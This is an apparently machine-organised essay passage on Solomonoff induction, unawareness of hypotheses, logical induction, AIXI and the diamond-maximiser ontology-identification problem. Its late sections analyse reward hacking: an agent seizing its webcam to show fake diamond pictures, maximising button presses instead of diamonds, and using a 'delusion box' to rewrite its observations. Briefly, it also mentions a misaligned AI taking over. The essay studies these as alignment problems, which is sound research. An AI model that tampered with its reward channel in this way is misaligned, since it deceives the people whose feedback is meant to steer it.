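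Hypotheses can also be merged. Let D be the hypothesis that a single chance event at the start selects A's sequence with probability 2/3 and B's with probability 1/3, and give D a weight of 3/8. The mixture of C and D then makes exactly the same predictions as the mixture of A, B and C, including a probability of 9/14 for a 1 after 010, even though B is no longer in the list.

The predictions do limit B's weight. The total probability that the three-program mixture assigns along B's sequence falls towards 1/8, so no way of writing the same mixture can give B more weight than that. Below that limit, the predictions do not determine B's weight. If awareness of a possibility requires a separate item with its own weight, as on de Canson's account, an observer could not tell from an agent's predictions alone which possibilities it was aware of. The observer would have to look at how the agent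 stores its hypotheses.

Universal mixtures have the same freedom. The proof in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that their two forms are equivalent shows how it arises. Every program for the universal machine begins with a code that selects some simpler machine, and the rest is input for that machine. Grouping the programs by their opening code turns the sum over programs into a weighted sum over hypotheses. Conversely, given any permitted set of weights, one can split each weight into powers of one half, assign each piece a code of matching length, and so build a universal machine that reproduces the weights exactly.

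The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg extended this result in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (2015). The usual definition uses fair coin tosses, but he proves that biased tosses give the same class of predictors, as does any other computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. If 1s come up two thirds of the time, a program of ten 1s has 1,024 times the weight of a program of ten 0s, although both are ten bits long. Yet with a suitable choice of universal machine, the resulting predictor can also be defined with a fair coin. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg stresses that these predictors are reliable because of dominance, which does not depend on how they are written down.

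Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, uses an older theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti to compare two ways of interpreting such a result. Suppose a predictor's probability for a string depends only on how many 0s and 1s the string contains, not on their order. De Finetti proved that such a predictor is equivalent to a mixture over coins with different biases, and inferred that we could stop talking about a coin's "unknown bias". Solomonoff had similar sympathies, and liked one of Rudolf Carnap's methods because it went directly from data to probabilities without considering explanations. The other way is to use the theorem to find out what a predictor assumes. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's predictors assume the data follow some pattern that a computer could at least approximate. That is a claim about the world, but a very weak one that doesn't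 refer to particular things such as planets or guards.

### Making a structure fit almost anything

Suppose we fix one way of writing the mixture and pick a single program from it. We might hope that the program's internal structure determines what it is about. For example, program B could cycle through four internal states, printing a 1 in the second and a 0 in the others. On this view, B would be about whatever in the world has that structure.

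The mathematician Max Newman objected to this kind of proposal in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that what we know of the unobserved physical world is its structure, meaning how its parts are related and not what they are like in themselves. Newman replied that any collection of things can be given any structure, provided there are enough of them. For example, we can number four teaspoons in a drawer, say that each "leads to" the next, with spoon 4 leading back to spoon 1, and call only spoon 2 "marked". The spoons then have B's structure. "Leads to" is a relation in the mathematical sense, since it is a list of pairs. So to claim that some four things stand in some relation with B's structure is to claim only that there are at least four things.

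To rule out the spoons, we have to restrict which relations count. We could require each state to cause the next, so that interfering with one would change what follows. The guard's rounds and the turning wheel meet this requirement, but the spoons don't. Although this restriction is sensible and excludes most silly interpretations, it comes from us and not from the program.

Around 1980 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even a complete theory of the world leaves its words open to reinterpretation. If a room contains a guard and a wheel, we can swap what the two words refer to, so that "the guard" refers to the wheel. We can then compensate by letting "passes the sensor" be true of the wheel exactly when the guard passes the sensor, and by adjusting every other word in the same way. Each sentence is true in the same circumstances as before, so no list of true sentences can show which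 interpretation is correct. Putnam argued that it doesn't help to add that a word refers to whatever normally causes people to use it, because this is one more sentence, and "causes" can be reinterpreted too.

Many philosophers think this last move fails. David Lewis replied that a causal connection can fix a word's meaning even if nobody's theory mentions it. Lewis also held that some properties are more natural than others and so better candidates for what words mean. "Guard" picks out a fairly natural kind of thing on the ordinary dictionary but not on the swapped one.

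These replies work better for people than for programs. Unlike the word "guard", B has no community of speakers who use it. Once data arrive, B has a causal connection of a sort to the guard, whose rounds produce the bits that raise B's weight. But if a wheel produced the same bits, B would have the same instructions and the same weight, and it would be connected to the wheel instead. So what B is about, if anything, depends on facts outside B. Preferring simple interpretations would narrow the choice, but the simplest one is not always the one we want. The same difficulty arises when people train reporters.

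Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, asks in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012) what the method implies about whether we live in a universe that has no creator and runs on physics, or about the argument that we live in a simulation. It is hard to see how the programs in the mixture could settle either question, because every hypothesis is already a program running on a machine. A short program for the laws of physics could describe a universe that nobody made, or it could be the software on which somebody is running ours, and its instructions would be the same in both cases.

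### A claim that no program can express

People also understand some claims that no program in the mixture can match. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines aliens who tell Earth that the laws of physics are not all computable. They offer to sell sealed black boxes that they say solve Turing's halting problem. Each box takes one program an hour and reports whether it will ever stop. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes, and many people are ready to buy. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its prior covers only computable worlds, so it gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero and attributes the box's record to chance.

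Because the halting problem is undecidable, no hypothesis in the mixture predicts a perfect box's answers for ever. Most people would give the aliens' claim some small probability and raise it as the box passed more tests.

A mixture over observations has alternatives to guessing at chance, however, and would predict much better than the story suggests. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses eventually halts. As Chaitin explains, the first N bits of Ω are enough to decide which programs of up to N bits halt. We run all programs side by side and add 2^(−length) to a total whenever one halts. Once the total reaches the number given by those N bits, any program of up to N bits that is still running will never halt, because halting would push the total past Ω.

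Suppose the scientists ask about every string of up to 20 bits in order, treating each as a program. At one query an hour, the roughly two million strings would take more than two centuries. A program consisting of this method and 20 bits of Ω gives all the right answers. If the method takes 1,000 bits to write down, the mixture's total log loss over that period is little more than 1,020 bits, so the mixture comes to rely on the box's next answer. But it has no hypothesis on which the box is right for strings of every length, because each of its successful programs stops being reliable at some length.

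No finite series of tests could distinguish a perfect box from one that fails only on gigantic programs. The reasoning about the photon suggests that there is still something further to believe, though an instrumentalist may deny it. "The box is always right" is a simpler law than "the box is right about programs of up to 20 bits", just as "photons persist" is simpler than "photons persist until they are out of reach". The mixture gives more weight to the simpler law about photons, but it cannot do the same for the box, because no program computes the consequences of "the box is always right".

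A more powerful class of hypotheses does not remove the problem. If we replace ordinary computers with ones that can consult a halting oracle, the new computers still cannot solve their own halting problem, and the aliens could claim to sell a box that does. Dai once proposed measuring an object's complexity by the length of its description in set theory, which would cover the halting oracle and everything above it in the hierarchy of computers. Dai then noticed that this measure gives zero probability to a device that can tell whether any given statement of set theory is true. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* traces this gap to Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently strong formal language can define truth for its own sentences.

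The same post has a version based on Berry's paradox. For any probability distribution P, consider the smallest integer to which P gives less than some tiny probability. That description is short, so a distribution that favours short descriptions should give the integer a higher probability. One commenter objected that the description does not let anyone compute the integer, so the mixture need not give it more probability. The reply was that we cannot rule out something in physics that could find it. Dai's 2005 message leaves open whether induction cannot be formalised, whether we have yet to find the right formalism, or whether our intuition is wrong.

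### Imitating a believer

A popular reply to the story of the alien box is that people's brains presumably run on computable processes. If they do, some program in the mixture gives the same probabilities for the box's answers as a person who has come to believe the aliens. By the loss bound, the mixture's total loss then exceeds that person's by at most the length of the program, whatever is inside the box.

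That length may be large. If a program that imitates the person takes a million bits, the bound is no help during the first century of hourly queries, because even a predictor that always answered 50/50 would lose fewer than a million bits in that time. The program that uses Ω gives a much better bound. Still, the reply is correct about prediction, and the fraud-prevention system should not bet against the box's next answer.

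The mixture can include a program that imitates a believer in halting oracles without having the believer's concept. That program may well contain a model of somebody thinking about halting oracles, but the mixture uses only the program's output probabilities. Predicting what a believer would say is also different from agreeing, just as a historian can predict what an astrologer will advise and think the advice is nonsense.

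Sterkenburg notes that the formalism treats predictors and sources of data as interchangeable. If we read the imitating program as a source, it describes the bits as coming from a process that follows one person's opinions, which is false and is not what the aliens claimed. If we read it as a method of prediction, its weight reflects how well it has predicted, and it doesn't describe where the bits come from. Under both readings, none of the program's weight goes to the proposition that the box solves the halting problem.

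Someone who read the program, realised that part of it modelled a person, and found a way to question that person could still learn the concept of a halting oracle from the answers. This would be recognition, and it would depend on the reader's ability to interpret the program.

If brains are computable, the example also shows that a computable system can grasp a claim with uncomputable consequences. A program can contain the sentence "this box solves the halting problem" and reason from it, as a mathematician does, but it cannot print everything that follows from it. The limit comes from requiring a hypothesis to generate its observations or give numerical probabilities for them. A person can write down "the box will say yes if and only if this program halts", which is a definite prediction even when nobody can turn it into a number. The loss bound does not cover such predictions because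 it compares only predictors that supply numbers.

### A thousand digits of Ω

Another version of the objection replaces the box with a sheet of paper. The aliens hand over a thousand binary digits and say that they are the first thousand bits of Ω. We check the first few bits, later generations check a few more, and every one is correct. We become steadily more confident in the rest of the sheet. Chaitin proved that no program much shorter than N bits can compute the first N bits of Ω. According to the objection, the mixture must therefore keep giving each new digit a 50% chance of being correct, however many we have verified.

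The objection would hold only for an agent that had never seen the sheet, and this agent has the sheet among its observations. No short program can compute the digits from nothing, but a short program can copy them once they have been observed. It predicts that each checked bit will match the corresponding bit on the sheet. Another program treats each checked bit as a coin toss. Both need the same number of bits to encode the thousand digits on the sheet. If the instruction to copy takes 30 extra bits, copying starts with about a billionth of the weight of guessing, and each match doubles the ratio. After 30 matches the two are level. After 40 the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of copying, and the probability that the next bit will match is about 99.95%.

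The sheet also differs from the box in that the aliens' claim about it is finite. If the digits are right, we can use them to work out whether each program of up to 1,000 bits halts, by running programs side by side and adding up. This would take unimaginably long, but the mixture ignores running time, so it includes a program that reads the sheet and answers those halting questions correctly. For anything we could observe as a result of the aliens' claim, the mixture includes a program that predicts it.

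Even so, the copying program does not express the claim that these are digits of Ω. It would fit equally well if the aliens had filled the sheet by tossing coins and then rigged our checking equipment to agree. A mathematician who hears the name Ω knows that the sheet can help determine which programs halt. Nothing in the copying program indicates this, although another program in the mixture does use the sheet that way.

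## Is failing to recognise a hypothesis only a failure to compute?

An adult who has never worked out 17 × 23 has the concepts needed to do it and just hasn't done the arithmetic. Similarly, an agent that cannot tell that program B's bits record a guard might already have the concepts it needs, but have a much longer calculation to do. West (2026) makes a general case for this view in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*.

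In West's example, someone knows that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in factory farms per calorie. The person supports a campaign against beef until a friend points out that it may increase the total number of days animals spend in factory farms. The friend supplies no new evidence. West concludes that the person lacked only the computation that combines the two facts, and that unawareness in general is "ordinary logical non-omniscience", which means not having drawn every conclusion from what one knows. On this view, awareness growth is a kind of logical update.

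### A bound on changing one's mind

Suppose you are choosing between two actions. Let V* be how much better the first is according to an idealised version of you who has worked out every implication of what you know. Your current estimate of V* is v, and it changes as you think.

West assumes that you cannot predict the direction of these changes. If you expected further thought to lower your estimate by 1, you should lower it by 1 now. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with no predictable drift a martingale. A bookmaker who could foresee a drift in your beliefs could make money by betting against you.

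Let R be the expected total of the squares of all future changes. In a martingale the changes are uncorrelated, so R is also the variance of V* around v. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits the chance that unlimited reflection would reverse your verdict:

P(flip) ≤ 1/(1 + v²/R).

If v = 2 and R = 1, the chance is at most 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If v = 1 and R = 4, it is at most 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, which is too high to be reassuring. The bound is conservative because it holds whatever the shape of the distribution. If V* followed a bell curve, the chances would be about 0.02 and 0.31. But the bound cannot be improved without an assumption about the shape. For example, if V* is 0 with probability 0.2 and 2.5 with probability 0.8, its mean is 2 and its variance is 1, and the first action loses its lead with a probability of exactly 0.2.

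The bound requires a value for R, which West proposes to estimate from how much your verdict has moved so far. Suppose it has moved by 4, then 2, then 1, and you expect each change to be half the size of the one before. The squares of the remaining changes add up to 1/3, so with v = 2 the chance of a flip is at most 1/13, or about 8%. An unexpectedly large change would raise R again.

This method relies on what West calls the key controversial claim, that the largest considerations tend to come first. West defends it only for considerations that are large according to a person's own model. Someone choosing between two research projects thinks early about how long each would take, and only much later about which one their friend Bob finds cooler. If Bob later becomes an influential politician, his opinion may turn out to have mattered most, but the person's model gave them no reason to consider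 it earlier. The bound therefore covers what further thought would change, but not mistakes in the model or facts the person never had.

### What chess engines leave out

Chess fits this view well because the rules determine the consequences of every move, so unlimited computation would reveal them all. A beginner may see a capture that wins a pawn but overlook a pinned knight that makes the capture a blunder. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, searches for longer when the move it ranks first keeps changing. In West's example, it switches from a knight move to a bishop move on the 16th round of search, so it keeps searching. It switches back on the 18th round, and when the knight move still ranks first on the 20th, Stockfish stops searching and plays it.

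Pedro Afonso, a commenter on the essay, objected that an engine's heuristics work because developers have trained them on so many games that a new position resembles earlier ones. He added that engines can fail spectacularly on unfamiliar positions, and that nobody can assume the future will resemble the past. West replied that Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution and that only the estimate of R depends on familiarity, so some scepticism about that estimate is warranted. West is right, but this is a large concession, because an error in R can greatly change the bound. If v = 2 and you estimate R at 1 when it should be 16, you get a bound of 0.2 instead of 0.8.

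Another commenter, Jim Buhler, asked whether the argument would still hold if players could not see their opponent's pieces. Hiding the pieces would mean that the players also lacked evidence. To add a failure of recognition, we could give the engine the rules for moving the pieces but not the rule that defines a won position. It could then generate every possible game and still have no basis for ranking the moves. West's model assumes that the reasoner can evaluate any outcome the search reaches.

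### Possibilities too coarse to evaluate

Anthony DiGiovanni, whose essays West was answering, thinks that people often cannot evaluate the outcomes they have in mind. His essays are about impartial altruists, who want to choose actions by their consequences for everyone, however distant. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that the possibilities such people can conceive of are crude groups of possible worlds. For example, "A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals takes over" includes worlds where the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and worlds where it leaves humans 1% of the resources. One reasonable weighting might give the two kinds of world 0.8 and 0.2, another might reverse them, and the evidence favours neither.

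Suppose an action is better than doing nothing by 10 units in the paperclip worlds and worse by 10 units in the others. Its expected advantage is +6 on one weighting and −6 on the other. DiGiovanni keeps both numbers instead of averaging them, and counts an action as better only if its expected value is higher on every reasonable weighting. Acting and doing nothing are therefore incomparable here.

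Dividing the possibilities more finely would not remove the problem. The number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features, so ten yes-or-no features already give 1,024 categories, and each would still contain very different worlds. DiGiovanni adds that the possibilities people think of are probably a biased sample. For example, someone who likes to act may notice more reasons for acting, and it is hard to say how far to correct for this.

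*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) argues that considering possibilities too coarsely is more than uncertainty, because we cannot say what we are trading for what. Under uncertainty, we can still specify the outcomes and how they trade off, even if we have no idea which will happen. Critics reply that people are always limited reasoners, yet they manage everyday decisions. DiGiovanni answers that coarseness matters only when the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, which is usually not the case in everyday decisions.

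The bound cannot settle this disagreement, because it starts from a single number v. An agent that can justify only a range from −6 to +6 has no verdict to reverse. West would say that the agent should keep thinking until it reaches a verdict, while DiGiovanni would say that thinking might not produce one.

Coarseness also differs from misspecification, in which the truth lies outside one's class of hypotheses. If the world is computable, a universal mixture includes a program for it, so the truth is inside the class. An agent that cannot interpret that program still has only a coarse idea of the world it describes. With the aliens' halting box, by contrast, people understand the claim even though no program in the mixture expresses it.

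The two debated the historical record in *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), a public question-and-answer session in July 2026. West said that recent years had brought altruists better evidence about familiar considerations but few new hypotheses, and recalled reading about the problem with small animals in a 2007 essay. DiGiovanni replied that people had often been only coarsely aware of such risks, and had arguably given them too little weight because they did not know specifically how things could go wrong. To decide between these accounts, we would need to know whether people could have worked out the specifics from what they already knew. In some cases they clearly could not. Another participant mentioned the alchemists who developed gunpowder while looking for eternal life, and it is hard to believe that they could have foreseen modern warfare just by thinking more.

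### Learning a truth and learning a meaning

Like the standard models of belief, standard probability theory cannot represent the kind of learning West describes, because it requires certainty about every theorem. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) note in *Logical Induction* that a reasoner would have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating that digit.

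Their alternative, a logical inductor, gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities as a slow theorem prover supplies proofs. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Simulated traders try to profit from mistakes in the prices, and the inductor sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), uses West's term for the problem in its title.

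West cites this work in support of the martingale assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's current probabilities come to match the later probabilities it expects to have, but only in the long run and with an error that shrinks over a series of questions. They also prove that no computable function can give, for every provable sentence, a time by which the inductor will be confident of it, so there is no general way to calculate in advance how much thought a logical question needs. West's stopping point depends on the extra assumption that large considerations come first.

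Garrabrant and colleagues assume a language whose sentences have an interpretation, for example as claims about numbers or computer programs. Their algorithm never uses the interpretation, which is left to the people who read its prices. It receives from the theorem prover only information such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true". If a sentence costs 40 cents and its denial costs 45 cents, a trader can buy both for 85 cents and be sure of collecting a dollar, without knowing what the sentence means.

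The same algorithm could also learn from observations if some of its sentences described the bits of a webcam image. Given the sensor's readings, it could learn how they relate to program B's output, and might predict a bit of that output before it finished calculating it. It would have no sentence about a guard unless somebody added one and connected it to the others.

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) comes closer to the problem of meaning. It develops the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea that rationality should depend on the worlds a person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other kind of thinking. These may include logically impossible worlds whose contradictions the person has not yet noticed.

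Suppose you have credences in three sentences, X, Y and Z. Z in fact means "X or Y", but you do not know this. For you, there are eight possible combinations of true and false. Learning what Z means eliminates four of them:

- three in which Z is false although X, Y or both are true
- one in which Z is true although X and Y are both false.

None of your three sentences states what you have learned. A fourth sentence that did would not help, because you would first have to learn what it meant. Pettigrew concludes that a theory of logical learning needs both episodes in which you learn that a sentence you already entertain is true and episodes in which you eliminate possibilities directly.

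Coming to recognise program B could be an episode of the second kind. An agent might have the label "a guard passes" without knowing how it relates to the bits, and then rule out the combinations in which the label and the bits don't match. But Pettigrew deliberately leaves open how people eliminate possibilities. West's account fits if Z is an abbreviation whose definition you have stored, because you can look it up. But if Z is a bare label, you can't work out what it stands for by reasoning about X, Y and Z.

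Pettigrew also argues that an agent with unlimited computing power and memory ought to know every logical truth, since reasoning could improve its decisions and would have no downside. This does not imply that the agent would know what every label means.

### An agent with unlimited computing power

An agent that could complete any computation instantly, even an infinitely long one, would know every bit that every program in the mixture will print, every theorem about how those programs work, and each program's exact weight. By West's measure, it would have nothing left to think about, so its R would be zero.

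This agent can consider whole simulated worlds instead of a few broad categories, so much of the coarseness that DiGiovanni describes would disappear for it. In the question-and-answer session, DiGiovanni says that a good enough theory of the future would have to compress a very complex web of factors and still be practical to compute, and that something like the Schrödinger equation would not count. West could accept this objection, because it is about computation.

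Difficulty in choosing the weights is harder to attribute to a failure to compute. DiGiovanni suggests that the universal prior itself may be "irreducibly imprecise". The three-program machine illustrates how that could matter. After 010, the probability of a 1 is 9/14, but it is 5/14 on a machine that swaps the codes for A and B. A bet that wins $14 if the next bit is 1 and loses $14 if it is 0 therefore has an expected value of +$4 on the original machine and −$4 on the other. Both calculations are complete, and further reasoning about the programs will not show which machine to use.

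Now suppose somebody asks the agent which programs contain diamonds, as an agent built to make diamonds would need to know. It can describe any pattern in any program's memory, but it has no information about which patterns count as diamonds. If it cannot answer, the cause is not a lack of computing power.

A defender of West's view could reply that nobody has yet asked the agent a definite question, and that once somebody does, interpreting a program is a computation like any other. We might define a diamond as a lattice of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, and define carbon atoms by how they behave. We could then ask for the simplest way to match parts of a program's memory to such atoms while preserving causes and effects. The agent could answer by searching through every possible matching.

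This reply is correct, but most of the difficulty lies in writing the specification. If the specification doesn't restrict the matching, Newman's argument applies and any program with enough memory counts as containing diamonds. Different restrictions can give different answers. Program B contains a guard if a guard is anything that sets off a sensor one hour in four, but not if a guard must have legs. The agent can answer instantly under either definition, but nothing in program B shows which definition the questioner meant.

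The agent could try to work this out as well. If its observations include people talking about diamonds, it can look for the definition that best fits how those people use the word. That may be enough for ordinary cases. But the agent also needs a rule for what counts as the best fit, including in worlds nobody has talked about, such as one whose physics has no atoms.

If brains are computable, the mixture also includes a program that applies the word "diamond" as people do. The agent still needs a way to identify that program as the one that answers the question.

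## Can an agent choose well with hypotheses it cannot interpret?

An agent that makes diamonds needs some way to find them in its hypotheses, whereas an agent that only collects reward can read the rewards directly from each hypothesis's predictions. The standard model of a reward-collecting agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 by combining the universal mixture with decision theory.

### How AIXI chooses

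In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, such as moving a limb, and receives from its environment an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might get 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 the rest of the time. A hypothesis is now a program q that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a one-line rule for choosing the action aₖ in cycle k of a life of m cycles:

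aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W

Here W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q that print the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ … aₘ.

The rule is easiest to read from the right. W is the total weight of the programs that print one particular history, including the part that has already happened. A program whose output doesn't match the past contributes nothing, which is how AIXI learns. The bracketed term is the reward the agent would still collect in that history. The maxima run over the agent's actions, and the sums run over what the environment might send back. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent will see each reply before it acts again.

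Suppose two programs remain, A with a posterior of 0.6 and B with 0.4. (These are not the A and B of the three-program machine, which took no actions as input.) They print these rewards:

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 12 | 4.8 |

With one cycle left, AIXI takes action 1. Without A it would take action 2, so A has influence.

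Suppose two cycles are left, with the same rewards available in each. The first reward reveals which program is right, so the agent can choose the better action in the second cycle. Starting with action 1 then yields 10 + 10 if A is right and 0 + 12 if B is right, for an expected total of 16.8. Committing to action 1 for both cycles has an expected total of only 12. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because the formula already includes the later reward that information makes possible.

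The condition on q concerns only q's output. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and its environment as two machines that cannot read each other's work tapes, which hold their own "secrets". In a later overview, Hutter remarks that any ontology is "implicit in these programs". AIXI can score every opaque hypothesis without making that ontology explicit, and it would choose the same actions if someone explained all the hypotheses to it.

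### In what sense AIXI chooses well

AIXI and the mixture it uses are uncomputable, so AIXI can serve as a standard but can't be built. According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI maximises expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, but none does better on this average.

The average depends on the prior, and a bad prior can do permanent harm. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly believes that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. Suppose the policy earns 0.1 per cycle, departing from it would actually earn 1, and the prior gives this belief a weight of 99%. The expected reward for departing is then 0.01 per cycle, so the agent follows the policy. While it does, the hypotheses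 with and without the zero-reward penalty predict the same observations, so the agent never gets evidence that could distinguish them.

The dominance property protects a predictor from a bad prior because the data arrive regardless of its predictions, but an agent may have to act to get the data. Understanding the threat would not help, since an agent that understood it perfectly and gave it 99% probability would also obey.

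An agent can even do without hypotheses about its environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, whose hypotheses predict only its return, the discounted sum of its future rewards. For each action, AIQI uses a mixture of these hypotheses to predict the return, rounded to a fixed scale. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return and occasionally takes one at random. It never simulates the environment or plans ahead.

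Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's long-run performance can come arbitrarily close to the best achievable. Their proof requires the mixture to include the correct predictor of AIQI's own returns. This condition is demanding because those returns depend on AIQI's choices, which depend on the mixture. But the hypotheses contain very little to recognise. One might amount to "after this history, action 2 tends to return about 0.7".

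Successful agents may still contain much information about the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a proof that one can construct an approximate model of the environment from any sufficiently general agent that reasons over long horizons. The extended result also covers less general agents and agents that act partly at random, although randomness makes the recovered model less accurate.

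This makes it unlikely that a very capable agent could lack structure, whatever its designers built in. But an observer constructs the model, and the agent may not be able to consult it. The original proof also assumes a finite environment whose states are fully observable. It recovers the transitions between states, but nobody could work out from those alone which states contain diamonds.

### Two readings of the same program

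Suppose now that the agent's goal is to have as many diamonds in the world as possible. Programs A and B have the same weights as before, 0.6 and 0.4, but they don't print the number of diamonds, so somebody has to find the diamonds in the programs' internal states.

On one reading of those states, action 1 produces ten diamonds in A and none in B, while action 2 produces none in A and twelve in B. The expected numbers are 6 and 4.8, so action 1 is better. But eight of the ten "diamonds" in A may be part of a computer model that someone inside the simulated world is running. A second reading excludes those eight and counts only two diamonds in A.

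| | Diamonds in A | Diamonds in B | Expected diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1, first reading | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Action 1, second reading | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Action 2, either reading | 0 | 12 | 4.8 |

The second reading makes action 2 better. The programs, their weights and everything they print are unchanged.

The agent could try to treat the reading as uncertain too. If it averages the two counts, it should take action 1 when its credence in the first reading is above 75%, since A then contains more than eight diamonds on average. But the mixture does not supply that credence. Both readings are of the same program, so every observation has the same probability under each, and Bayes' rule cannot favour either. DiGiovanni, who counts an action as better only if it wins on every reasonable weighting, would presumably call the two actions incomparable if both readings were reasonable.

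More data about which program is right would not remove the problem either. Suppose the agent becomes certain that A is right, and action 2 produces three diamonds in A on both readings. Action 1 is then the better choice on the first reading, where it produces ten diamonds, but the worse choice on the second, where it produces two.

### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, turned this difficulty into an open problem, which is to specify a program that would make about as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an unphysically large computer. Human values are complicated and disputed, so Yudkowsky chose a goal that seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. Yudkowsky scores a history of the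 universe by the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way.

A simplified version of the problem removes most difficulties other than ontology identification, which is the problem of finding what in an unfamiliar model corresponds to a concept defined in another model. In this version, the agent runs on a computer that the rest of the universe can affect only through its inputs, and it meets no other agents like itself.

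Arbital's companion page *Ontology identification problem* separates two problems. We may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, because quarks may be made of something we haven't discovered. Even if we knew, we might not know how the agent's model represents diamonds.

AIXI's hypotheses are programs. If AIXI has a webcam, we know what a program's output means, because each bit the program prints is a prediction of a bit from the webcam. Nothing else in the program has a fixed format. Even if a program contained an atom-by-atom model of the world, we would have no general rule for calculating the number of diamonds from its memory.

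In Arbital's most extreme example, a program makes good predictions by simulating a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves. The program gives this civilisation a reason to predict AIXI's webcam. A formula for counting real diamonds would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and find a concept resembling "diamond" among them. It would also depend on the civilisation having already worked out how many diamonds there were in AIXI's world.

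This example is far-fetched, but it is a fair test of any rule meant to work for arbitrary programs. It also shows why a rule that looks for carbon lattices in memory could go badly wrong, because the simulated universe may be full of diamonds unrelated to the ones AIXI could make.

### Why not reward pictures of diamonds?

Since AIXI can maximise any reward that arrives in its input, we could reward it for seeing diamonds. For example, a person could inspect the world and press a button when they find diamonds, so AIXI would not need to recognise them itself. Hutter had something like this in mind in 2003, when he wrote that humans would eventually be the agent's environment and would dictate what is good and what is wrong.

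The weakness of this plan is that AIXI would maximise button presses, so it would make diamonds only as long as that was the best way to get the button pressed. Rewarding images from the webcam has the same weakness, because AIXI could build a device that seizes the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this with an imaginary "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises their argument. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let the maximum reward be 1. Using the box is worth at least P. If r is the average reward the agent expects when the box exists but it doesn't use it, not using the box is worth at most rP + (1 − P). For r = 0.8, using the box is certainly better once P exceeds about 83%, and the agent can bring P arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring.

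Ring and Orseau make related arguments about agents that try to reach a goal defined by their observations and agents that try to predict correctly. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. Such an agent might understand its situation fully, including exactly which observations are fake, but its goal refers only to the observations.

### AIXI-atomic

If the trouble is that AIXI's programs can have any format, we might require a particular one. In an example on Arbital, programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them build an agent called AIXI-atomic. Its hypotheses are all simulations of classical atoms. Each simulation represents an atom by its type, which is 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Diamond is then easy to count by looking for objects of type 6 whose list contains exactly four other objects of type 6.

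The example needs some generous assumptions. Classical physics gets some everyday phenomena wrong, so the programmers add special rules that reproduce everything they have observed. They also give the agent a fixed way of translating simulated light at its webcam into predicted bits. With these in place, AIXI-atomic works much like AIXI:

- It starts with a prior over atomic universes and updates it on what the webcam shows.
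- For each action, it runs every universe forward and counts the diamond.
- It averages the counts by the universes' current weights and takes the action with the highest average over some finite period.

Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A person who wanted diamonds would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. AIXI-atomic cannot reach this conclusion, because it has no hypotheses in which the world is made of anything other than atoms. The simplest atomic universe that fits the data now contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam.

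So AIXI-atomic tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the computer. Arbital makes no firm prediction about what it would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make many diamonds in our universe. It behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quantum physics but cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. Such an agent scores every action the same in a quantum universe, so those universes do not affect its choice.

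AIXI-atomic may keep predicting its webcam input very well, so prediction errors would not alert it that anything was wrong. It can read every atom in its leading hypothesis, but it cannot read the computation those atoms carry out, which is where the diamonds we care about are represented. Fixing the format of its hypotheses made only their outermost layer readable.

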